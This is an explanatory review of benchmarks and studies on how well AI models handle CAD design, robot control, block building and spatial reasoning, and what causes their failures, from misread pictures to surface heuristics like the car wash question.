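The plate comes from *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (De Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026), which tested seven open models on 97 problems covering simple plates, boxes, cylinders and L-shaped brackets. In its system, LLMForge, the model fills in a form instead of writing free-form code. The form gives the type of part, its dimensions and the positions of its holes, and a program builds the part from it. The system then draws the result, sends the model a list of faults and lets it try again, up to three times. It keeps the best version, so corrections can't lower the final score.

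The four best models, which included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-3-27B, scored between 0.885 and 0.890 out of 1, and each produced valid solids for at least 96 of 97 parts. These scores are less impressive than they seem, because a model earns 0.40 for filling in the form correctly and producing a valid solid, even if the dimensions are wrong. The form also leaves much of the spatial work to the program, such as working out how the two legs of a bracket meet.

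Cylinders had the lowest scores, which may be partly because of the scoring method. One measure is how much of the surrounding rectangle a part fills when viewed from above. A perfect disc fills only π/4 of it, or about 79%, so even a correct upright cylinder loses points.

### Bolts, brackets and springs

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) is a much harder test. It contains 17,900 CadQuery programs for parts in 106 families, such as gears, springs, drills and brackets. Engineers designed the families, and about half follow published industrial standards. The table gives the paper's best scores for general-purpose models, out of 1.

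| Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program for a part shown from four sides | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with thinking | 0.318 |
| Answer questions about a part from pictures | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.587 |
| Answer questions about a part from its program | not stated | about 0.838 |
| Change a program as instructed | GPT-5.3, with thinking | 0.865 |

The second and third tasks use matching questions, so most of the difference between their scores must come from reading shapes in pictures. When Zhang and colleagues used blank pictures, answers to the picture questions scored 0.375, so Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only about a third of the points that the pictures made available. On questions about a part's design dimensions and proportions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.426, compared with 0.418 for blank pictures.

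When models wrote programs from pictures, they often got the outer shape roughly right and the details wrong. Four examples show different kinds of failure:

- GPT-5.3 drew a bolt without its thread. Nearly everyone knows that bolts have threads. Designers sometimes leave them out of CAD models to save computing, but here the task was to copy a part that had one.
- A model stretched the outline of a bearing cap in the wrong direction. The shape was similar to the original but faced the wrong way. This is a spatial error, although a designer who noticed it could fix it in seconds.
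- A bracket with a twist in the middle became two brackets at right angles, without the twisted section between them. Anyone can see the twist in the picture, but turning it into code requires knowing the right command.
- A model gave a spring evenly spaced coils all the way along. The German standard for this spring calls for closer coils and flat ends, so that it can stand upright and press evenly. Few people outside engineering would know the rule, though the flat ends are visible.

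The bolt is the clearest lapse of common sense. The bracket and the spring are weaker evidence because they involve specialist knowledge as well as a visible feature.

Training helped mostly with the kinds of part a model had practiced on. Zhang and colleagues trained a very small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on BenchCAD. It then scored 0.763 at writing programs from pictures of the kinds of part it had practiced on, more than twice the best frontier model's score. On ten families of parts, it scored 0.821 when its training had included them and 0.460 when it had not included them. Zhang says in a summary of the project that practice on gears helped surprisingly little with springs. The gain on SpaceCast-Bench was similarly specific to the questions used in training.

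Scores on the first task have risen sharply since May. AnotherWrapper's leaderboard *BenchCAD (With Tools)* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 84.3% on September 1, for a version in which the model can check pictures of its own work. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the model, because the tools probably help and the scoring may differ too. Anthropic (2026) uses its own implementation of BenchCAD and in June corrected its description of the grading.

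### The models of autumn 2026

A more recent comparison, *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), tests frontier models on 100 tasks in FreeCAD, a free design program. Its results, published on September 24, cover 13 systems, each made up of a model and the software that lets it use a computer. In 40 tasks, the system has to rebuild a part from an engineering drawing. In another 30, it has to create a part from a written description, and in the last 30 it has to create a part and then a changed version.

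Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest overall, with 61.0%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 56.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 56.8%. These differences are too small to rank the three reliably. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 84.7% on the drawings, 22 points more than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. It scored 50.9% on new parts from descriptions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the tasks that involved creating and changing a part, with 44.4%, but all 13 systems scored zero on five of those tasks.

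In 2025, most models couldn't describe Karvonen's brass rod, so 84.7% from drawings suggests that models have become much better at reading a part's shape. The drawings make the task easier in one respect, because they state the dimensions, whereas the pictures in BenchCAD show only the shape.

The low scores on descriptions partly reflect strict marking. Each part gets one score, g, for its shape and another, s, for its dimensions. The overall score is 2gs/(g + s), or zero if either score is zero. When a task lists ten or more dimensions, each wrong or unmeasurable one lowers s by 0.1, so ten of them reduce it to zero. One task, a flat plate with 18 openings, listed 86 dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5 got 74 of them right but scored zero because it missed the other 12. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 86 right and scored 0.999.

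On another task, a connector with 44 listed dimensions, Claude Fable 5.1 again got every dimension right but scored only 0.419, because its shape score was 0.265. Some of that could also be due to the marking, because the shape measure depends partly on how the software divides the surface into faces. Two identical parts can score differently if their designers built them differently.

An overall score of 61% therefore doesn't mean that 61% of the parts are usable. A low score also doesn't show a lack of common sense, because placing 18 openings correctly from 86 numbers takes patience and skill with the software, and most adults would fail without training. A second version of BenchCAD, released in October, adds dimensioned drawings and assemblies of several parts.

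People who use these systems for real work can be more positive. *Artificial Intelligence doing CAD* (tspi.at, August 2026), a practitioner's account, reports that the strongest hosted models could handle complex engineering tasks lasting several hours, while models running on the writer's own hardware could not. The parts it describes are for 3D printing, which builds an object up in layers. A printer doesn't have to clamp the part or reach around a clamp with a drill, so 3D printing avoids the problem that made Gemini's plan for the brass rod fail. The account doesn't report how many attempts failed.

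### Does the design work?

A part can match its drawing and still fail in use. To test function directly, *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields of engineering. A program simulates each design or calculates its performance, and the design passes only if it meets every requirement. For example, a structure may have to carry a load without exceeding a weight limit.

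OpenAI's o3 did best overall, passing 34.4% of the time over three attempts per task. Results varied widely between fields. Every model scored zero on analog circuits. On the seven tasks about mechanical systems, o3 with more reasoning did best, passing six of 21 attempts (28.6%). On the 13 tasks about structures, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 50%. o3 was also inconsistent. It passed all three attempts on only about 61% of the tasks it passed at least once.

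These models are from the first half of 2025. Of the 101 tasks, 81 concern things like computer chips, operating systems and signal processing, and most adults couldn't do any of the 101. EngDesign therefore provides little evidence about physical common sense, and none about the models of late 2026.

Two newer benchmarks apply the same idea to CAD. *CAD-bench*, from a 2026 workshop, has 17 tasks that range from basic solids to screw threads that must fit together and gears that must turn each other. *CADEngBench* (2026) checks whether a part responds properly when a designer changes one of its dimensions, and whether parts connect through valid joints. It found that models struggled to change a working design and to assemble parts precisely.

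### Changing an existing design

Most CAD work consists of changing something that already exists. Zhang calls this the models' weakest area, but the scores in BenchCAD don't clearly support that. GPT-5.3 scored 0.865 on changes, far above any frontier model's score for writing a program from pictures. The two scales differ, however. The editing score measures how much of the difference between the old part and the intended one the model removed:

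(new overlap − old overlap) / (1 − old overlap)

The overlap is the volume that a part shares with the intended part, divided by the total volume the two cover. If the old part has an overlap of 0.90 and the model raises it to 0.98, the model scores 0.8, because it made 0.08 of the possible 0.10 improvement. The models could nearly always make simple changes, such as replacing one number, but did worse when a change affected several features. Every model scored near zero when it received only a picture of the intended result, because the picture didn't include the new dimensions.

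McCarthy and Perrett (2026), of the software company Autodesk, tested more natural requests. Professional designers looked at existing CAD models and asked for changes by speaking, pointing and drawing, as they might with a colleague. Other designers carried out the requests without trouble. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from late 2025, were given the same requests and could inspect and correct their work up to ten times. Even for GPT-5.2, the best of the three, human experts judged far fewer changes acceptable than for the designers.

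In one example, GPT-5.2 perfectly carried out a designer's request involving wheels, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing useful. Gemini 3 Pro roughly understood the request but put the wheels where people wouldn't expect them. That mistake has little to do with a lack of trade training, because most adults have a good idea of where wheels go.

McCarthy and Perrett also scored the changes automatically, with geometric measurements and with AI models that looked at the results. Neither method's scores closely matched the human experts' judgments. BenchCAD and Parametric CAD Bench both rely on automatic measurements, so a high score on either may not mean that a designer would accept the part.

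## What happens when they control robots or build things?

A robot's mistakes show at once, whereas a mistake in a drawing can go unnoticed until someone tries to use the part. If a model predicts that a block will stay where the robot puts it and the block falls, the model can detect the error. Acting is harder than answering questions because errors accumulate. To put a plate on a stove, a robot arm has to find the plate, reach it, line up the gripper, grip the plate, carry it and set it down. If it gets each of the six stages right 60% of the time, it completes the task less than 5% of the time, unless it detects and corrects its errors.

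A robot can fail even if the model controlling it has common sense, just as a sensible adult would do badly on their first day operating a crane. The model may react too slowly, control the motors badly or receive too little information from the robot.

### High-level and low-level control

In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, tried to find out how much depends on the connection between model and robot. Under low-level control, the model itself decides each movement, down to the force of each motor. Under high-level control, it gives a command such as "walk forward", and separate software turns that into movements. The twelve models in the study controlled robots in four ways:

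- Direct control: the model chooses the motor forces at each step or, for a robot arm, a small movement of the gripper.
- Code: the model writes a program that reads the sensors and moves the robot.
- Training: the model designs the training of a small neural network, which then controls the robot.
- A pretrained controller: the model steers a network that other people have already trained.

Most of the tests used simulated robots. Controlling a legged robot in real time requires about 83 commands per second, but even a model that writes no reasoning tokens takes 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce one. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the legged-robot simulation while the model decided, so the model's slowness can't explain those results.

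Even with the pauses, no model got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up. A four-legged robot was easier, and the best models wrote programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough to show that it was stable. Failures like these are weak evidence about common sense, because nearly all adults can stand up without being able to state the force that each joint needs.

The robot arm was fixed to its base, so it didn't have to balance. It was given 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The model received new pictures after every movement. Under direct control, the models succeeded in between 0 and 5.5% of attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. Models reached and touched the right object much more often than they finished the task.

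The models failed partly because they misjudged where objects were. On ten of the tasks, Berman and colleagues let the models move a cursor over the gripper camera's image to identify the object at that point and get its distance. Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%. Without the cursor, it had evidently worked out what to do with the plate in many cases but couldn't locate it precisely enough to grip it.

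### Steering a trained controller

The models did far better with MolmoAct, a network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the model could accept, change or replace it. But MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the models, because they overrode good proposals. Mythos Preview overrode good proposals more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and got worse results. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, its proposals were bad, so overriding them helped, and Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a significant share of attempts.

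*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) shows the gap between high-level and low-level skill just as clearly. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs to connect to a real robot dog's sensors, steer it and detect a beach ball. It took under ten minutes in total on the four tasks that both human teams had finished in 2025. The faster team, who were not roboticists and had help from an older Claude, took three hours. But Opus 4.7 couldn't program the dog to nudge the ball back to its starting point. People managed this with a hand controller after some practice, because they could see the ball go off course and correct the next push. Their own programs for the task also failed, so Claude's failure reflects the difficulty of writing such a program more than a gap in everyday knowledge.

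By November, the 5.5% figure was out of date for robot arms. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-6 Astra on 12 sets of tasks, in which it controlled the arms directly without training for the tasks. The model had to state the purpose of each action, such as gripping the eraser, and a second copy of the model judged whether the action achieved it. In about half of the successful attempts, the model recovered from at least one failed action. Overall, it recovered from 57.7% of its failed actions, which is why errors accumulate more slowly than the arithmetic for six stages suggests.

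Most failures came from gripping objects, lining them up or bumping into things. Only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order. That figure is weaker evidence of common sense than it seems, because Du and colleagues compared each action with the purpose the model had stated. If the model decides to do something foolish and does it well, the action counts as a success. A quarter of the attempts with no failed actions were still unsuccessful. In those cases, the model must have chosen the wrong steps, stopped too soon or run out of turns, unless the judge missed a failure.

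The way a model gives its commands still matters. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), models that set the arm's joints directly succeeded 20% of the time, and those that wrote out a series of movements at once succeeded 40%. *VIA* (2026) reports success rates with an interface built for coding agents of 38% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. A low score on a robot test can therefore reflect a clumsy interface as well as a weak model.

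### Gaps, invisible walls and the way home

Some of Berman and colleagues' tests need very little motor skill. The model steers a simulated robot dog through a pretrained controller, which handles the walking, and sees pictures from a camera at the front. Four of the eleven tasks come close to everyday common sense:

- Fitting through gaps: the robot has to cross a series of walls with openings of different widths, so the model must take the size of the robot's body into account.
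- Returning home: the robot follows colored markers along a winding path. The markers then vanish, and it has to get back to the start from memory.
- Invisible walls: the goal is in plain view, but something the robot can't see blocks the direct route, so the model has to try another way.
- Recalling a layout: the robot wanders around an area with several parts, and the model then answers questions about where things were.

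Mythos Preview had the best average over all eleven tasks, 54.1 out of 100, with no limit on its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40. On the invisible walls task, Opus 4.6 scored 15% and the newer Opus 4.7 only 3%, although Opus 4.7 did 11 points better at returning home. Scores on some tasks include credit for partial progress. Berman and colleagues ran only 100 trials per model and setting across all the tasks, so the average is more reliable than the score on any single task. They conclude that the models can complete simple navigation but reliably fail when they must keep track of their position for long or plan a whole route in advance.

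In one task, the model had no camera and had to use a map of an L-shaped hallway to write every command before the robot moved. Models generally struggled at first. Mythos Preview did well after seeing one practice run, while the other models needed more. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded on a longer course, even after 20 practice runs, so they had apparently learned one sequence of commands rather than a general method.

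Every model did better when it was given a compass that reported the robot's heading in degrees. Someone walking down a corridor can feel a turn, but a model that gets occasional pictures has to infer from them how far it has turned. Some of the low scores therefore come from a missing sense. That can't be the whole explanation, because people find their way around video games using only the picture.

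Tests on a real robot dog produced mistakes that are easier to recognize. Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can ahead but treated it as out of the way because it was to the left of a mark at the center of the picture. The dog walked into the can, caught a leg and dragged it for a couple of meters. The model had treated the robot as if it had no width, the same error that the gap task tests for. Grok 4.1 Fast steered toward the reflection of its target, a table, in a glass door until someone stopped the robot. None of the models completed a loop around the office hallway. They walked past openings or proceeded as if they had already turned a corner when they hadn't.

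Stronger models can make similar mistakes for a different reason. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, Claude Fable 5 programmed a drone to find and follow a person in an office. On four of five subtasks, its best run matched or beat a system built by people working with coding agents, and it followed a person more closely than that system did. But the three-dimensional map it built from videos of the office was inaccurate, and it flew the drone into a wall where it expected a doorway. Fable 5 surely knows that drones can't fly through walls, but it was wrong about where the wall was.

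### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) uses a household errand that requires as little motor control as possible. The robot, from Andon Labs, is similar to a robot vacuum cleaner: small and wheeled, with a camera and a map but no arms. The model controls it through commands to drive a set distance, turn, go to a point on the map, take a photo or send a message. The errand is to deliver butter to someone in the house, and five subtasks test separate parts of it. Each model attempted each task five times, and three people operated the same robot through a web page without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand.

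| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
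| The whole errand | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 23% | 95% |

These scores are from October 2025, and all four models are now more than a year old. With five attempts per task, a score of 20% means one success.

The third and fourth tasks are the closest to common sense. When the robot arrives at a desk and nobody is there, a person controlling it asks where the user went, but no model did. When the robot brings someone butter, a person controlling it waits for them to pick it up, but Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery. Neither task requires fast reactions or fine movements, and the models had a command for sending messages. One of the three people also left too early, so people don't always wait either.

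Some of the other scores are misleading. Opus 4.1 got 0% for finding the butter, but in one attempt it suspected the right bag and then became disoriented while moving closer to check. Sharrock and colleagues count this as a failure, although they think looking again is better than guessing. Its 60% for planning a route seems to have been luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line toward the kitchen, regardless of the walls, and the robot sometimes drifted around the corner after repeated failed attempts.

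At first, the models drove the robot down the stairs. After the experimenters explained that the robot had wheels, the models began to avoid stairs, so they could use this fact once they were told it. But they often mistook stairs for ramps or other surfaces. One model understood the danger and moved the robot closer to take a warning photo of the stairs, but it misjudged the distance and drove the robot off the edge.

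### Building with blocks

In *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Princeton University, a model directs a simulated arm to build a given structure out of cubes. The model receives, as text, the position of every cube and the target positions for the centers of certain cubes. It can tell the arm to pick up a cube and place it at given coordinates and at any angle. With text input and these commands, it seldom has to interpret a picture or control the arm's movements itself. In the main experiment, each model had three attempts at a structure and wrote itself notes about what it had learned.

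GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash took this test in early 2026. They averaged over 90% on the 23 easy structures, which need only careful picking and placing. They almost always failed on the 27 hard ones, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved two.

One hard structure is a T made of three cubes, with two side by side on top of one. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so the center of each upper cube is 2 cm from the middle, exactly above the edge of the lower cube, and a slight nudge makes it fall. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this. Half of its diagonal is 2.8 cm, so its corners then reach 8 mm beyond the centers of the upper cubes and hold them up.

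Claude Opus 4.6 noted correctly that the cubes barely overlapped, but it kept placing them the same way. After the last attempt, it concluded that the T couldn't stand without outside support. In its notes, it mentioned setting a cube at an angle as an unlikely idea, but it never tried this.

*AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, describes two other structures. In one, four cubes fit together on the floor only if each is turned by 45 degrees. Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to put a cube where another already was, although it had all the positions, and attributed the problem to an inaccurate gripper. In the other, two stacked cubes have to stay in mid-air, which the arm can do by lifting both and holding them there. The model instead guessed that an invisible base might support them, even though the cubes in its first attempt had ended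 up on the floor.

Ghugare and colleagues think the main bottleneck is exploration. The agents nearly always took the action they expected to complete the structure immediately, and hardly ever tried something just to see what would happen. Three short attempts may leave little time to experiment, but Opus 4.6 spent its attempts at the T repeating a move that had already failed, so it would have lost nothing by turning a cube.

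A stronger objection is that these are puzzles. No group of people has tried them under the same conditions, and many adults might not think of turning the lower cube either. One of the other structures is based on a mathematical problem about how far a pile of blocks can overhang, and failing to solve that doesn't show a lack of common sense. But nearly every adult knows that a cube won't fit into a space that is already full, so trying to put one there does show a lack of common sense.

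### Looking before deciding

The models in BuilderBench are old now, but newer ones also explore too little. In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) hid something important in each of ten tasks in simulated kitchens. In one, the labels are on the undersides of mugs, so the robot has to lift or tilt each mug to read them. In another, the kitchen is dark, and the robot has a single gripper for both carrying a lamp and picking things up. The model signals that it has finished by having the robot press a button.

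Six models took the test in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. The best succeeded in 24% of 500 attempts. Liu and colleagues then gave three of the models the hidden information and tested the necessary movements one at a time. The strongest of the three could carry out most of them, so motor control was not the main problem. In many failures, the model decided before it had seen everything it needed to, such as all the faces of a cube that it had to sort by its markings. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault in a test of ten models, which sometimes stopped before the objects were in the required state.

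The 24% reflects strict scoring, since one wrong cube fails the whole attempt, and there is no human score to compare it with. Some of the tasks would also take a person a while, such as working out by trial and error the order in which a puzzle box's bolts open. But checking the underside of every mug before choosing one takes only patience. The models also disturbed other objects while searching and rarely put them back, even when the task depended on it.

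## What causes the failures?

A robot that doesn't put a mug back where it found it may have misjudged where the mug was, lost track of it, or not considered that its position mattered. The score is the same in each case. To tell the causes apart, researchers change one thing about a task and see whether the model does better. There are four main explanations, and they predict different results:

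- The model misreads the picture. If so, it should do well when it gets the same facts as text.
- The model sees the scene correctly but can't transform it, meaning that it can't work out how things would look from another side or after something has moved. It should do well when nothing has to move, or when a tool does the moving.
- The model has the knowledge, but a surface heuristic determines the answer. A reminder or a different wording should restore the right answer, and a more tempting cue should cause more errors.
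- The knowledge was never in the training data. Reminders should then be useless, but training on suitable examples should help.

A single mistake can have more than one of these causes, and some results are consistent with two of them. For example, when training fixes a failure, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or had it but not the habit of using it.

### Misreading the picture

Another model classified 73% of the errors in Humanity's First Exam as failures of visual perception. This classification shows that the answers didn't match the pictures, but not where the information was lost.

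*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) tested models on the same 15-by-15 grids drawn in two ways, as dots and hash signs and as filled squares without gridlines. Claude Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 got about 91% of the cells right when copying out the symbols, but they could not accurately locate the filled squares. Most cells were empty, so a model that marked every cell empty would have scored between 58% and 89%, depending on the grid, which makes the 91% less impressive than it looks. The dots also mark the empty cells, which makes it easier to count along a row, so the gap may not come only from the change from symbols to squares.

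*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of the frontier models of late 2026. In the task the models found hardest, they saw pictures of an object made of 10 to 15 colored cubes, taken from two opposite sides, and had to say how many cubes there were of each color. People got every color right 93.3% of the time, while the best model did so 7.2% of the time.

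Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, scored 3.0%. Its score rose to 52.4% when the researchers laid the same cubes out as flat tiles, and most of the remaining errors came from confusing gold with yellow. The model can evidently count colors, but not on a solid object whose cubes partly hide one another, where it has to combine two views.

The researchers then tested whether the counts had reached the part of the model that writes the answer. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the counts using only the numerical input to this part. The probe got every color right for 65.0% of the objects, so the information was usually there and the model failed to extract it. Training on 800 similar objects gave the probe an advantage, but when the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on the same objects, without changing the part that processes pictures, its score rose to 68.6%.

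Even then, the model didn't use its counts consistently. The number of cubes of each color determines which colors are most common. But when asked for the most common colors, the trained model answered correctly only 35.0% of the time from the pictures, compared with 74.2% when it received its own counts as text.

A model can also read a picture correctly and then ignore it. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) describes an experiment that put a false statement about a picture into a small model's reasoning. The picture showed 2⁸ = 4ˣ, so x is 4, but the statement gave the wrong exponent. The model still read the right exponent from the picture when the statement stood by itself, but it used the false one and answered 5 when the statement began with "Looking at the image".

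### One room from four viewpoints

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow a scene from one viewpoint to another. Each of its 1,000 questions has four computer-generated pictures of one room from different positions. Three show the room unchanged. The other shows it after a change, such as a chair being turned, and the model must pick out that picture.

In one example, a basketball is missing from two of the pictures. One picture doesn't include the place where the ball should be, so nothing is wrong with it. The other shows that place empty, so it is the answer. Most questions include an unchanged picture that looks suspicious in this way.

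Ten people, who together answered each question once, scored 83.3%. GPT-6 Astra Pro, the best of six models, scored 39.7%. The other five scored below the 25% expected from guessing because the suspicious pictures misled them. The table shows the results by what had changed.

| What changed | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped places | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| An object's type, shape or color | 97.0% | 83.2% |
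| The whole room became its mirror image | 95.0% | 64.4% |
| An object disappeared | 98.0% | 61.4% |
| An object moved | 71.6% | 27.2% |
| An object turned | 76.0% | 7.2% |

GPT-6 Astra Pro usually noticed when the wrong object was in a place, so it could see what was in the rooms and match the pictures. It failed mainly when it had to judge whether an object had moved or turned, or only looked different because the camera had moved. In an earlier 100-question trial, Cao, Xu and colleagues replaced the suspicious picture with a clear front view. The model then got every question about swapped and missing objects right, and its score on moved objects rose from under 30% to over 60%.

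*Lost in Space?* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models were almost perfect at telling left from right within a single picture, but that models struggled to work out how the camera had moved between two pictures.

Cao, Xu and colleagues also tried several kinds of help on 100 of their final questions.

| Help given | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Advice on how to compare the pictures | 40 |
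| The same advice and a list of the six kinds of change | 48 |
| Building a 3D reconstruction of the room | 47 |
| The same advice and the true camera positions | 61 |

The first row makes the help look more effective than it was. The researchers chose the questions so that exactly 24 of the model's original answers were right. On 100 random questions with the same mix of changes, the model would have got about 54 right. Some of the original wrong answers were probably bad luck, so asking again without help might have raised the score.

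The scores of 40 and 61 are the fairest to compare, because only the camera data differs between them. On moved objects, the camera data raised the score from 20% to 70%. With the true camera positions, a model can calculate where an object should appear in each picture. Without them, it has to estimate the viewpoint first, and it evidently does this badly. That would also explain why the model solved only three of the 20 questions about moved objects when it had to build a 3D reconstruction from the pictures alone. Turned objects remained difficult, with a score of 39% even with the camera data.

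Training helped too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 21.9% on 201 questions about rooms it had not trained on. After training on 700 other questions with their answers, it scored 33.3%. When the training data also included explanations of what had changed and which pictures proved it, the model scored 41.8%. As in the experiment with colored cubes, training did not change the part of the model that processes pictures, so the improvement came from better use of information it already received.

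The largest gain was on turned objects, from 24% to 58%. Some of that gain may come from learning to distrust the suspicious pictures, which needs no sense of space. The trained model was also unreliable. When the researchers showed it the four pictures in four different orders, it answered only 11.9% of the questions correctly in all four.

### A tool that does the rotating

If models see objects correctly but can't rotate them internally, a tool that rotates the objects should solve the problem. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) tested this with 40 problems about stacks of cubes. Each problem shows one stack and three others, and the model must say which of the three is not a rotated copy of the first. Guessing would score 33%, and people scored 79.2% in an earlier study.

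GPT-5.2 scored 50% without help. It then received a tool that held a three-dimensional copy of each stack. The model could give a command such as "left:30" any number of times, and each time the tool turned the stack 30 degrees and returned a new picture. Over ten runs with the tool, the model scored between 50% and 62.5%, a gain of at most five problems.

The model used the tool to look at the stacks from more sides, then described them to itself in words, such as a flat square of four cubes with a fifth underneath. Hayashi and Hirata never saw it turn one stack until it matched another and confirm the match. When they let the model reset matching stacks to exactly the same orientation, it scored between 85% and 97.5%, so it could tell whether two pictures were the same, and the task itself was not too hard for it.

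A simpler test suggests that GPT-5.2 can't tell which way an object has turned. It saw pictures of an object before and after a 15-degree turn and had to name the direction. It named one of six directions correctly, which may have been luck, since it answered "right" four times. When the object tipped down, the model said it had tipped up because the top was visible. A model that can't recognize the last turn can't choose the next one, so the tool is of little use to it.

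These results suggest that models lack more than a way to rotate things. VGGT, a specialized system trained to work out camera positions, uses the same basic design as language models. It found the rotation between two pictures of a stack in 41 of 80 cases, while GPT-5.2 with the tool found it in 14. The difference most likely comes from training rather than the type of network.

### Equivalent wordings

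If models failed only because they misread pictures, rewording a question about a picture would make no difference. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* with TableTest, 4,032 pictures of two objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. They asked models which object was on which side, wording the question in eight ways.

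Llama 3.2 was right 98% of the time when asked whether one object was to the left or the right of another, 86% when judging a statement true or false, and 26% when filling in both blanks in "The [blank] is to the left of the [blank]". All three questions depend on the same fact, and the model could name at least 96% of the objects when shown each one alone.

Khemlani and colleagues showed three models a picture of the table and asked them to choose a statement that was false. All three scored below the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers described the table in words instead, two of the three scored about 85%. Those two models understood the question, so their difficulty was in combining it with a picture.

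The three models were small, and frontier models now handle left and right in a single picture. But wording still matters for robots. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) compared equivalent instructions for three robot-control models and found an average difference of 12.2 percentage points in how often the robot put the object in the right place. When the task was to put mustard to the right of a box, the robots succeeded in 20 of 24 runs with one wording and in two with the other. The wordings differed in both the order of the objects and the word for the relation, so it isn't clear which mattered.

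### Rewording the car wash question

The evidence for surface heuristics is strongest in text-only tasks, where models can't fail by misreading an image. In the car wash experiments, Jo's records suggest why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when told to set out the situation, task, action and result. This instruction made the model write down the task before answering. In all 17 correct trials, it wrote that the task was to get the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task in terms of the person. The words a model has already written influence what it writes next, so stating a goal that mentions the car makes it more likely to recommend driving.

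The model also had the necessary knowledge when it got the bare question wrong. When Jo replied, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", it corrected itself 95% of the time, although that reply reveals the problem.

The same instruction mostly failed inside longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* attributes this to lines such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage a model to give its conclusion first. One answer did recommend walking before correctly explaining that the car had to be there. But 33 of the 40 answers to longer prompts never mentioned that requirement, so the model usually didn't reach the right reasoning at all. Nobody tested the prompts with only those lines removed.

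Li and colleagues measured how strongly the short distance affects the answer. For seven open models, they calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. If s is above zero, the model prefers walking. They did this at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car as essential would keep s below zero at every distance to the car wash, with no reason for distance to matter.

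Instead, the preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance much as it did for coffee. The car wash lowered s by a roughly constant amount that differed between models. Six of the seven models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving only at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but it followed the same pattern. Its s was only 0.9 for coffee 10 meters away. Changing the destination to a car wash lowered s by about 2.5, to roughly −1.6, which makes driving about five times as likely as walking. The model was right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. All seven models took the car into account, but they weighed it against the distance, as if a short enough walk could make up for leaving the car at home.

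Reminders work best when they are specific. On Li and colleagues' 100 matched pairs, stating the missing fact, such as that a couch is far too heavy to carry, raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 16 points. Most of the other models gained at most 7, since they seldom missed such facts. General advice did little. Three general prompts tested on four models produced only one clear improvement in selectivity, of 0.04. When told to list the necessary conditions first, GPT-5.4 identified hardly any more of the real requirements and applied more imaginary ones. Jo found a much larger gain, but on a single question that the model had always got wrong.

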